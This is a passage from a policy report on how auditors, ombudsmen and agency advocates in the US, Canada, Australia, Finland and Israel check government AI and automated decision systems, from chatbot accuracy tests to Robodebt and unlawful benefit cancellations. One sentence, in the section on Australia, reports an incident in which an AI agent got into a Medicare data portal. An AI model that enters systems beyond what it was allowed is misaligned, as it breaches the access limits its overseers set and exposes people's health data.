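However, a case advocate who saw the fault would most likely put it down to an employee's carelessness, because an employee made the decision. Suppose that the agent handles 50,000 replies a year and drops something important from 3% of them, affecting 1,500 people. If one in 30 of those people went to the Advocate, roughly the rate for wage verification holds, she would receive 50 such cases among some 230,000. They would involve different missing documents and different employees, and the files might not mention the agent.

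TIGTA would need far fewer cases. At the same error rate, auditors who compared 100 summaries with the original letters would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one important omission, and they would know at once that the software had caused it. They could also estimate how often it happened, which the Advocate could not do from its 50 cases. But TIGTA would first have to decide to examine the summaries. In the chat audit, the auditors tested the chatbot about seven months after starting and warned managers three months after that. On the same timetable, auditors who started in January 2027 would warn managers privately that November and publish their report in November 2028. By then the IRS might have extended the agent to other work.

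GAO might be the first of the three to learn that the agent exists, if it asked for the inventory again. IRS policy requires staff to enter a new AI use as soon as they start it, though GAO found 11 that took a year or more to appear. An entry would show the agent's purpose and whether it was in operation, but it wouldn't contain the employer's letter. GAO would probably be the last to find the omission unless Congress asked for a test of the agent itself.

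The Advocate could, with little effort, improve her chances of connecting related cases while the tool is still a pilot. She could ask the IRS to keep every summary with the original pages and to mark each file in which the agent had written one. Her 50 cases would then share a mark that a search could find.

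## Tax and benefit systems examined from outside in Canada, Australia and Europe

Many tax and benefits agencies in other countries have no equivalent of the Taxpayer Advocate or TIGTA, so outsiders have to check their software. Between 2019 and 2026, some auditors and ombudsmen in Canada, Australia and Europe checked such software by phoning the agency with tax questions, and others by comparing a program with the statute it was supposed to apply.

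### Calling the Canadian tax agency

Between February and May 2025, auditors from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency with general questions about taxes and benefits. They didn't need special access, since anyone can call. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that only 17% of the answers on individual taxes were accurate.

The auditors also had access that the public doesn't have. They listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls, 51 on each of three subjects, and judged the answers real callers received.

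| Share of answers that were accurate | Auditors' test calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls about the caller's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Real callers with general questions did better than the auditors on every subject. The auditors' choice of questions may explain part of the gap. The figures in the middle column are also based on very few calls, probably about ten each, because only about a fifth of the calls that agents answer are general.

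Even so, the number of wrong answers must be large. Agents answered about 7.2 million calls on individual taxes in the 2024–25 financial year. If a fifth of those calls were general, and between 50% and 83% of the answers to them were wrong, callers got between 700,000 and 1.2 million wrong answers. This is a rough estimate, as the audit gives no total.

The CRA accepted the findings but told a parliamentary committee that 167 calls was a small sample (Canada Revenue Agency, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). The sample behind the 17% was even smaller, because the 167 calls covered all three subjects. If about 50 of them concerned individual taxes, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, which is still very poor.

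The CRA also said the Auditor General had confirmed the agency's figure of 94% accuracy for calls about a particular taxpayer's file. The auditors found similar accuracy for individual taxes and benefits, but 71% for business taxes.

The CRA's internal checks were too generous. Its evaluators rated every business call in one sample accurate and complete. The auditors reviewed the same evaluations and rated 90% of the calls accurate and only 50% complete. In one case, an evaluator passed a call after assessing a single answer, and the agent's other answers were wrong. The auditors also found that when an evaluator noticed a wrong answer, the CRA did nothing to correct what it had told the caller.

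People who file their taxes incorrectly after bad advice from a call centre may have to bear the cost. Tax lawyer David Rotfleisch believes they have no legal recourse, CJME reports.

### Six questions for a chatbot

The auditors also tested Charlie, a chatbot on the CRA's website. The government introduced it in February 2020 with a warning that it was still learning, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The auditors asked it six questions, two on each of three subjects, and it answered two accurately. Other free online AI tools answered five of the six accurately. MP Anthony Housefather told Auditor General Karen Hogan that he found the result "bizarre", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*.

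Six questions can show that a chatbot makes mistakes, but they are too few to estimate its error rate precisely. If Charlie answered 70% of all such questions correctly, it would still get two or fewer right in a random set of six about 7% of the time. A score of two out of six is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and five out of six with one from 36% to almost 100%. These ranges overlap so much that the test can't establish that the public tools were better, though they probably were. With 100 questions, the auditors could have measured Charlie's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. Typing them in would have taken a day or two, far less time than the 167 telephone calls, which averaged 50 minutes each.

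The CRA had recorded a 70% "accuracy threshold" for Charlie, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The auditors' test casts some doubt on that figure but can't rule it out. People had asked Charlie more than 18 million questions over five years, so the difference between 70% and 33% would mean millions of wrong answers.

Charlie was also an old kind of chatbot. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as rule-based, unlike generative AI. The CRA was already trying out a generative replacement, whose accuracy it put at about 90%, although it did not know precisely how many questions that chatbot had answered correctly for the public. Within weeks of the audit, the CRA planned to let the new chatbot draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. The extra pages should help the chatbot answer more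 questions, but they also give it more chances to use a page that doesn't apply to the person asking. The auditors' published test doesn't cover the new chatbot.

None of the audit's five recommendations mentions a chatbot. The CRA could carry out all of them and leave Charlie exactly as it was.

### The same faults eight years later

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada had also found problems with the accuracy of these call centres' answers in a 2017 audit. It noted that the CRA's own quality evaluations didn't check whether answers were right. The CRA agreed with all of the audit's recommendations.

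Callers had also struggled to reach an agent. In 2017 the CRA aimed to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, and it came close by giving many callers a busy signal. It later adopted a looser target of 65% within 15 minutes and a new telephone system that put callers in a queue. In 2024–25, after it had cut the number of agents by 22%, only 18% of calls reached one within 15 minutes. In autumn 2024 it also began turning callers away from agents again, and that year it sent 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering the option of speaking to an agent.

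The CRA says it acted on the 2017 recommendations and that new challenges have emerged since. It did start recording calls, retrain its agents and set up a new quality programme, and an audit office tracking its recommendations could reasonably have marked most of them as implemented. But agents had little reason to put accuracy first, because the accuracy and completeness of their answers made up 9% of their performance score, while keeping to their schedule and the length of their calls made up 45%.

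The return visit was useful because the auditors tested the Canada Revenue Agency's answers again. If they had only asked whether the agency now had a quality programme, they would have found one that reviewed more than 130,000 calls a year.

### Models without ethics assessments in Australia

The Australian National Audit Office audited how the Australian Taxation Office managed its use of AI. In February 2025 it reported that the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI were "partly effective". The tax office was using 43 AI models it had built itself. Under its own rules, each model needed a data ethics assessment covering issues such as fairness and privacy, but 74% of the models (about 32) had no completed assessment.

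A model without an assessment may still treat everyone fairly, but the tax office has no good way to show that it does. The auditors looked more closely at 14 models the office had deployed between July 2023 and May 2024 and found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring. If one of these models had started selecting the wrong taxpayers, the office might have learned of it only from complaints.

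The audit came closest to individual taxpayers when it examined the models for work-related expenses, which employees can deduct from their income. The tax office had checked these models for two possible biases. But it had little evidence that it had considered whether the data were suitable, and its regular reports included no baseline for measuring the models' effect. These findings concern the tax office's records, so they don't show whether the models had wrongly queried claims such as a nurse's deduction for her uniform.

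Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh explained in her foreword that her office is auditing governance for now because it is still developing the capability to test how AI tools work in practice. In its financial audits for 2023–24, 56 public bodies told the office they used AI, and it chose the tax office first for this new kind of audit.

The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations, including one to complete the missing ethics assessments. It had already planned to introduce monitoring for all its models by December 2026. In its reply, it also said it was glad to have helped the auditors benchmark their approach to similar future audits. Auditors in a new field probably have to learn from the agencies they audit, but this gives those agencies some influence over what auditors look for.

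### Readiness in twelve countries

In March 2026 twelve audit offices, including those of Estonia, France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland, published a joint examination that dealt even less with individual cases. Israel's audit office coordinated it. According to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the offices chose nine subjects by vote, including national strategy, budgets, regulation, information security and staff. They turned these into more than 92 questions, though not every office could get an answer to every question.

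All twelve countries reported a shortage of AI experts. All had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published AI guidelines. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget, so it was hard to tell whether governments were spending enough to carry out their strategies.

The auditors set out to compare how prepared governments were, which affected what they could ask. Auditors can compare whether governments have an AI strategy even when the countries' laws differ. Wrongful refusals of benefits are much harder to compare, because someone has to open the files and apply each country's rules, and a country with few refusals might have fewer systems in use. The audit can therefore show that a government lacks the staff to check a benefits model, but not that the model has refused valid claims.

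The chapter on government projects comes closest to addressing the effects on people. Many countries reported that AI had made them more productive. But they didn't consistently evaluate their projects, and their indicators often focused on efficiency, which doesn't show whether people got the right decisions.

### Software that kept applying the old law

Australians who receive unemployment benefits have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so move into a "penalty zone", where a third failure without a reasonable excuse could lead to their payment being cancelled. Until April 2022, the law said that the government "must" impose this penalty. Parliament then changed the word to "may", so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but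 turned up later the same day.

The computer system did not change. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and entered the answer. If the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment immediately. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software had left officials no chance to consider the new question and that they had not considered it on their own, so the cancellations were unlawful.

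They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the number as 9,642, which apparently includes a footnote mark as the final digit.

The mistake started in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had prepared the change in the law. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automated system worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would require. DEWR told the ombudsman that it had seen no need to alter any process because the change was meant to reflect existing practice. Neither agency's quality checks caught the error.

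The ombudsman, Iain Anderson, learned of the fault from DEWR staff, who briefed his office in November 2024, more than four months after the department had paused the cancellations. The Australian Council of Social Service, which campaigns for people on low incomes, raised concerns in December. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman update on investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) dates the start of Anderson's own-motion investigation to 4 February 2025, almost three years after the first unlawful cancellations.

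Anderson established that DEWR could have stopped the cancellations sooner. It had draft legal advice about the risk in March 2024 but did not pause them until July, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. He concluded that DEWR appeared to have passed the risk on to job seekers instead of accepting it itself. An overseer inside the department might have seen the draft advice in March, though the lawyers might not have shared it. After the pause, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a different section of the law.

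The 2022 law also required DEWR's secretary to establish a framework to protect people who use digital employment services, covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. Three years later the secretary still had not done so. DEWR said it was waiting for the government to settle its general approach to automated decisions. Anderson replied that it could have made a framework and revised it later.

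The Ombudsman made seven recommendations, including that DEWR should not resume the cancellations until it was sure they would be lawful. The department accepted all seven, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). Services Australia accepted recommendations on consultation, training and checks.

A separate review by the consultancy Deloitte, which focused on the software, concluded that nobody could give assurance about the decisions the system was producing. This supports the ombudsman's findings. Deloitte later confirmed that some of the review's footnotes and references were incorrect and issued a corrected version, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*.

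### Paying people back

In December 2025 Anderson published a second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), on what had happened to the 964 people. By then 604 of them had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. That is roughly what a person on the benefit would have lost during the four weeks before payments could resume, so it would not cover much else, such as the cost of missing the rent.

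DEWR had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, so about 47 people were still waiting for their money. It had not recommended immediate compensation for the remaining 313 or so. To change that decision, those people had to find old records that supported a further claim. Anderson considered this unfair because the department had made the error. He recommended that it help people gather evidence before it decided, and that it consider non-financial losses. DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

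The second report also found that First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the system had unlawfully cancelled, but only 16% of the people using the main employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness. The disparity doesn't prove that the software treated First Nations people differently, because they may have been more likely to reach the penalty zone. Anderson found that reviews overturned many decisions by the private employment service providers, which record most of the early failures.

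The 964 may be a small part of the problem. Anderson noted concerns about cancellations under another section of the law, and a footnote to his report cites a Guardian analysis that puts the number of people affected by illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. He hadn't investigated those cases.

### The aged care tool

The ombudsman's next major inquiry into automation concerned the Integrated Assessment Tool for aged care. In April 2026, he seemed to be examining only complaints, not the algorithm, and critics told HelloCare that this was like auditing wrong answers without checking the formula. The charity MND Australia, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), asked him to examine the system itself because people with motor neurone disease were among those affected.

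The report, published on 26 October 2026, did examine the tool. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the ombudsman found that the health department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change the tool's result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to introduce a review for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, more than a year after the tool's launch.

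As in the benefits system, the aged care software left no room for a person's judgement. The law required that judgement before the government cancelled a benefit, so leaving it out was unlawful. For aged care, the reported finding was only that the arrangement was unreasonable. People who helped develop the tool told HelloCare that earlier versions allowed assessors some discretion, so someone had chosen to remove it.

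A finding that assessors need an override does not show whether the formula itself is wrong. If the tool systematically assigns too little care to people with a fast-moving illness, an override would help only those whose assessors notice the error. An audit office could test for such errors by comparing the tool's classifications with independent clinicians' judgements in a few hundred cases. The Australian National Audit Office, which lists the system as a possible audit, noted that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

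### Finland's missing law

In November 2019 Maija Sakslin, a Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman in Finland, decided that the Finnish Tax Administration lacked a proper legal basis for making tax decisions without any official taking part. Finland's constitution requires any exercise of public power to be based on an act of parliament, and it makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of what they do. No act clearly set out when a computer could decide a tax case alone, and when no official had handled a case, it was unclear who was responsible for a mistake.

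Sakslin didn't need to show that the software had miscalculated anyone's tax. An advantage of a legal standard is that an overseer can apply it without testing the system. But Sakslin couldn't order the Tax Administration to stop, and parliament took more than three years to fill the gap in the law.

The law she found missing has been in force since May 2023, so her decision is now mainly of historical interest. Under the amended Administrative Procedure Act, a Finnish authority may decide a case automatically only if nothing in it needs an official's individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, so an authority can't use a machine-learning model to make the decision. The authority must tell people that it decided their case automatically. Unless it granted everything they asked for, it must generally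 give them a free way to have the decision reconsidered. A related law on information management requires authorities to document and test these systems and to say who is responsible for them.

The Australian cancellations would probably have failed this test from the day "must" became "may", but Australian law is less settled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the courts have not yet given definitive guidance on whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion.

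### Unlawful treatment and weak management

In these examinations, the ombudsmen tended to find that an agency had treated people unlawfully or unreasonably, while the auditors tended to find that it had managed its AI badly. This is partly because the offices have to decide different questions. Anderson had to form an opinion on whether the agencies had acted contrary to law. The Australian auditors had to say whether the tax office's arrangements were effective, which they could do without opening any taxpayer's file.

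The offices also chose their cases differently. Anderson opened his investigation after the department told him about a likely breach. The auditors picked the tax office because it uses technology extensively. An ombudsman who investigates reported wrongs will find more of them than an auditor who inspects a large user of AI, even if the two are equally thorough. There are too few cases to tell how much of the pattern comes from how they were chosen.

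The ombudsmen's reports also discuss management at length. Much of Anderson's first report deals with poor consultation, failed quality checks and delay, which an auditor could have described similarly. He reached these subjects by asking how the unlawful cancellations had happened. An auditor who began with the quality checks might never have compared the software with the amended law.

The Canadian audit is the clearest exception, because the auditors measured what people actually received from the agency. Conditions were unusually favourable, and outsiders can't test a fraud model as easily. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights sets a standard by promising accurate and complete information, and the auditors could call the agency like anyone else and ask questions that had right answers.

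Other auditors besides Canada's federal ones have also looked at results. Much of the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, is about management. For example, it found that only 3% of civil servants had completed the training on responsible use of AI. But according to CP24 (2026), the report also found inaccuracies in the AI note-taking that some family doctors use. In the US, TIGTA tested the IRS's collection chatbot by asking it questions. When audit offices choose to and have the means, they can measure what people receive from a system.

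Measuring wrong answers does not by itself help the people who received them. The Australian benefits agencies had records of all 964 people whose payments the system had unlawfully cancelled, so they could write to them and pay most of them back. The Canadian auditors found a problem that may have affected several hundred times as many people, but their test calls could not identify any of them.

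## Dividing the work among the offices

Auditors and ombudsmen tend to notice different faults, so a government with several overseers has to decide which office should look for each kind of fault and which should press the agency to correct it. Finding faults and pressing for corrections often suit different offices.

### Who should handle which fault

| Fault | Who should look for it | Who should press for correction |
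|---|---|---|
| An urgent wrong in one case | Embedded advocate | Embedded advocate |
| The same error across thousands of cases | Auditor with the full data, alerted by the advocate | Auditor, for the software; ombudsman, for repayments |
| A rule without a legal basis | Ombudsman who can read the legal advice | A court or the legislature |
| Missing tests or records | Auditor or inspector general | The same auditor, on a return visit |
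| Waste | Auditor | The legislature, through the budget |

An advocate inside the agency is well suited to handling urgent wrongs if she can give orders. Without that power, she could do little more for a taxpayer than an ombudsman who telephones the agency.

When an error repeats across thousands of cases, the advocate can spot signs of it in its files, and the auditor can use its data to count the cases. The agency would find it harder to refuse to change the software once a public report had given the number. An ombudsman is better suited to the repayments, because it already judges whether agencies have treated people fairly. In *Inquiry into the use and governance of artificial intelligence systems*, a submission to an Australian inquiry, the Commonwealth Ombudsman argues that it would be unfair to rely on people's right to challenge such errors when the agency already knows about them.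 It wants agencies to plan, before adopting AI, how they would find and measure large-scale errors.

A rule without a legal basis is harder to catch, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. According to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a policy paper by an independent MP (Chaney, 2026), the scheme calculated welfare debts for more than 400,000 people from 2016 to 2019. The software could take a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year, even though entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 a fortnight while unemployed. According to BTW Media, officials had recognised while planning the scheme that the law would need to change.

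The ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements such as clearer letters and more help. The averaging continued until 2019, when the government accepted in a court case that it couldn't prove a debt by averaging alone. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services intentionally misled the ombudsman during the investigation, according to Kate Chaney MP's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). An ombudsman is still the natural office to examine whether a rule is lawful, but it needs to read the legal advice itself rather than rely on an official's account.

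Government lawyers could catch some of these faults earlier. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells Australian departments that software can make an administrative decision only if legislation expressly authorises it. Departments that want this authority must consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a draft law.

People rarely complain about missing tests and records, so someone has to ask for them. Auditors can do this inside an agency and return a few years later to check whether the documents exist. Other offices can do some of this work from outside. Australia's information commissioner's office (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Only four disclosed in their required publications that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. Some of the others may not automate any decisions.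 Sinclair reports in *Report on Automated Decision Tools Calls for Curbs and Collaboration* that the New South Wales ombudsman counted 275 automated decision tools in state agencies.

No one in particular has much reason to complain about waste. If a benefits agency pays millions for a chatbot that few people use, each taxpayer loses a few cents and no claimant is worse off. An advocate might even defend an expensive tool because it helps a few of the people she represents. Auditors routinely compare costs with results, and the legislature can refuse to pay for the tool again.

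### Why inside and outside checks depend on each other

Each office still needs the others after the work is divided. Metzger (2009), in *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers*, argues that checks inside and outside the executive branch reinforce each other. Members of Congress can't question an agency about a model they have never heard of, and an agency can easily ignore an inside adviser who has nobody outside to turn to. Metzger also finds that US constitutional doctrine generally fails to connect the two kinds of check, and she considers whether it should. If it did, a court might, for example, give less weight to a benefits agency's judgement when the agency had overruled its own advocate without explanation.

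Sinnar (2018) describes a wider network that includes courts, campaigners and the media. Recent experience with inspectors general supports this view. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* concludes that the president has largely but not entirely brought them under his control, and that Congress bears much of the responsibility.

The legal scholar Neal Katyal warned in *Internal Separation of Powers* that the US had a "facade of external and internal checks when both have withered". A benefits minister could likewise claim that checks exist even if the advocate has no staff and no committee reads the audit office's reports.

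Outsiders depend on insiders most when an agency holds all the evidence, as it does with a fraud model. Canada's auditors, by contrast, didn't need an insider to tell them that a call centre's answers were wrong.

### Four ways to link the offices

The simplest link is for the advocate to send the auditor a regular file of cases. Each entry could give the type of decision, the software version, the reason for the hold and the evidence that settled it. If a marriage certificate had settled several hundred cases, the auditor would know what to look for in the agency's full data. Australia's health department received 834 requests for internal review of decisions by its aged care tool within months of the tool's launch, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A file of those requests would have given the national audit office a good reason to give the system higher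 priority for an audit.

Outside auditors should also examine the advocate. They could sample 100 closed cases and check whether her staff had recorded the software's part in each one and followed up any pattern. In the earlier example of combined detection, much of the outsider's benefit came from making the insider more candid. The auditors should not grade her on how many cases she closes, since she could raise that number by spending less time on each.

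The agency could keep one log of what the software received and produced, and give each overseer its own access. Agency staff shouldn't be able to alter the log or see what the auditors are searching for. If the ombudsman could read the same log, an official would find it harder to give each office a different story. But offices that rely on one log would all miss whatever it leaves out, so at least one of them should keep collecting its own evidence, for example by asking the chatbot questions.

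An overseer also needs a duty to pass on suspected systematic faults. Australia places a similar duty on members of its Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions. They have had to identify and report systemic problems since the tribunal opened in October 2024, according to the Attorney-General's Department. An advocate's duty should begin with a reasonable suspicion, because proof may require the audit she is trying to prompt. The duty would also make her position among colleagues easier, since she could tell the engineers that the law required her to report the surname fault.

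BTW Media lists six kinds of information that someone should have brought together during Robodebt: how many cases relied on averaging, how many people didn't reply, how far debts changed on review, tribunal results, complaints, and unresolved legal advice. Different people held different parts, and no public record shows that anyone used all of it to decide whether the scheme should continue.

### Secrecy and other costs

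Confidentiality law is the main obstacle. Even two agencies that run a programme together may need lawyers to confirm that they can share data. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) reports that Australia's tax office and benefits agency took outside advice on whether their exchange of payroll data complied with the confidentiality rules in three acts, on tax, social security and privacy, and were told that it did. An advocate who wanted to send taxpayers' cases to an auditor would face similar questions.

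Even with names removed, a recent marriage, a small town and a $3,000 refund may be enough to identify someone. An auditor who asked the IRS about a taxpayer's file could also reveal that the taxpayer had contacted the advocate, which she had kept secret. A law could let the advocate send case data in bulk to auditors who have the same duty of secrecy, and her staff could ask people for consent before passing on anything more.

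Several overseers may ask an agency for the same documents. A shared list of past requests would save time, provided no office had to wait for another to finish.

Gaps in oversight are more dangerous than duplication because nobody complains about an audit that doesn't happen. In spring 2026, neither Australia's ombudsman nor its audit office seems to have been testing whether the aged care formula gave people the right level of care. The two offices could prevent such gaps by agreeing in writing who will test each high-risk system and by what date.

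Agencies can also use one overseer's work to deflect another's. A manager might tell the auditors that the ombudsman has already dealt with the matter, or answer a harsh report by quoting a mild one. The ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt covered how the agency ran the scheme but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. If each office stated prominently in its reports what it had not examined, an agency would find it harder to present a review of its letters as approval of its software.

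### Canada: a commissioner inside the ministry

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022 would have regulated businesses, not public agencies, but the dispute over its enforcement was also about where to place the overseer. The AI and Data Commissioner would have worked inside the industry ministry, with powers delegated by the minister. The law firm Blakes contrasted this with the Privacy Commissioner, an independent agent of Parliament.

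Critics objected mainly that the minister in charge of oversight was also responsible for helping the AI industry grow, as Scassa pointed out in *Regulating AI in Canada*. A witness told a Canadian House of Commons committee that this arrangement was "prone to regulatory capture". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022) wanted the commissioner to be an agent of Parliament, with an independent tribunal to impose penalties. The lawyer Barry Sookman called the bill "an affront to Parliamentary sovereignty", according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told*.

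Fasken's *A Roadmap for AI Regulation in Canada* (2023) explains that the government planned to begin with guidelines and education so that businesses had time to adjust before they faced penalties. A commissioner in the ministry could have worked closely with the people writing the rules, and the bill left many rules to be written later, including the definition of a "high-impact" system. This is a fair argument for starting the team in the ministry, but not for keeping the commissioner there once enforcement began. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so Canada tested neither approach. A benefits ministry that oversaw its own AI would have an even sharper conflict of interest, because it would be judging a system it had chosen and paid for.

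### Australia: a recommendation to consider a new body

In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would check the technical side of these decisions and their effects on people, including fairness and bias. The government accepted the recommendation, which committed it only to considering the idea. It listed the work as "ongoing" in November 2024, and the audit work was still under way in March 2026, according to BTW Media.

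The government has meanwhile been working on the rules such a body would apply. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. According to iTnews, the government has since told the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government also proposed a regulator for AI safety in November 2026. That proposal followed an incident in which an AI agent got into a Medicare data portal, which is a different problem from a department's own software wrongly deciding a claim.

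Chaney thinks the oversight body must be independent of government, and suggests the Commonwealth Ombudsman. She argues that Robodebt was unlawful from the start, and that nobody found and fixed this because independent oversight was too weak. The ombudsman can already assess whether an automated decision is lawful, but has limited resources and no mandatory rules on automation to enforce. In September 2026 she introduced a bill to change that. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists it as before parliament. According to the site's machine-written summary, it would create a public register of systems and give the ombudsman review and audit functions. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes groups for older and disabled people that want safeguards soon. One group said governments should not automate important decisions now while "promising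 to work out the rules tomorrow".

The government's best argument for its order of work is that auditors need standards to audit against. It has also said it will examine existing safeguards before deciding on an oversight body, which could avoid creating another office with overlapping powers. But the ombudsman found 964 benefit cancellations unlawful under existing law, so the lack of a complete framework doesn't justify leaving the office short of engineers.

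Expanding the ombudsman's office would probably be quicker than creating a new body. According to AustLII's *Complaining about Commonwealth Decision Making*, the office already carries out audits and inspections as well as handling complaints. But it also publishes the government's voluntary guide to automated decisions, so it might hesitate to criticise a system that followed the guide.

A new body would still depend on people knowing that software had affected them. Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) tests current safeguards against an imaginary flawed scheme and begins by asking how citizens would find out that it was automated. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people (Neely, *Australia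 is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, 2026). This will only partly help, because a general statement in a privacy policy won't tell a claimant whether software decided her case.

### The United States: a civil rights office in every agency

The *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would put oversight inside agencies. It would require every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees certain algorithms to have a civil rights office with experts and technologists working on discrimination and related harms. Each office would report to Congress within a year and then every two years.

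The bill's sponsors want its civil rights offices to combat bias wherever federal agencies manage AI, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lee Reintroduce Legislation to Mandate Civil Rights Offices* (2026). A supporter argues in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Endorses the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act* that having to report harms would give agencies an incentive to find and prevent them. An office inside the agency might also learn about a system early enough to change it.

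The case against the bill is that these offices would be easy to control. The bill doesn't specify who appoints their heads, protect them from dismissal, give the offices a right to the agency's data, or let them report without the agency's approval. The Homeland Security dismissals showed that an office created by statute can still lose its staff. Because reports are due only every two years, a system could also launch, cause harm and be withdrawn before the next one.

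The bill covers machine learning, other AI techniques and processing of "similar or greater complexity", so it probably wouldn't cover simple averaging like Robodebt's. It would handle the surname fault better, because marital status is one of the characteristics it protects. The bill expires with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Israel: one head for audit and complaints

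In Israel, parliament elects one person to be both State Comptroller and Ombudsman. Combining the roles makes it easier to oversee AI. If 50 people complain about the same benefits system, the auditors can find out without negotiating a data agreement. The ombudsman's staff can also borrow the auditors' engineers, so one small team of specialists can serve both functions.

The disadvantage is that both kinds of oversight depend on one appointment. If parliament chooses a timid head, both complainants and auditors suffer. The office may also have to hear a complaint about a system that its auditors have praised, and the complainant could reasonably wonder whether anyone there wants to reopen the question.

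Combining the ombudsman and audit offices also does not guarantee that complaints will guide the audits. Israel's combined office led the twelve-country audit of AI, but the nine subjects that EUROSAI lists did not include complaints about government decisions.

### A benefits agency launches an AI assistant

Suppose a benefits agency launches an AI assistant that answers claimants' questions and summarises their letters for the officials who decide claims. In its first month, it has 100,000 conversations and gives a wrong answer in 5% of them. One claimant asks whether she has to report a few weeks of seasonal work. The assistant tells her to wait for her annual review, and eight months later the agency demands $1,200 back.

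The agency should have an embedded advocate, because this claimant needs someone to stop the recovery and find out what the assistant told her. The advocate would need at least:

- power to freeze the recovery of money while she looks into a case
- access to every conversation and summary, with the original letters and the version of the assistant
- technical staff whom she hires and appraises herself
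- a budget and tenure that the agency's managers can't threaten
- a right and a duty to report suspected repeated faults directly to the auditors and the legislature

The advocate should comment on the assistant before its launch but shouldn't approve it. Laguarda (2021), in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight*, warns that inspectors general lose independence when they take on work that parallels their agency's own programmes. An advocate who had signed off on the assistant would have the same problem when the first complaint arrived. She should give her advice in writing, so that auditors can later see whether she raised the right questions and how the managers answered.

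The audit office, rather than the agency, should test the assistant's accuracy. The assistant gave 5,000 wrong answers in its first month, but the seasonal worker won't complain for eight months because she doesn't know hers was wrong. Auditors could ask the assistant 200 questions with known answers in the first week. They would expect to find about ten errors, which would put the true error rate between roughly 3% and 9%. The ombudsman should judge whether it is fair and lawful to recover money from people who followed the agency's own advice. Auditors should also review the advocate's work every few years.

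The agency's managers would have to correct the assistant, and they should have a repayment plan before the launch. If the logs are complete, the managers can find everyone who asked about seasonal work and write to them before the debts build up.

Three separate offices would be excessive for a country of 300,000 people, where the advocate might be a single person with personal ties to many of the agency's managers. Such a country would probably do better to combine audit and complaints in one office, as Israel does, and have one member of that office work at the agency with access to the logs. It could borrow testers from a larger country's audit office.

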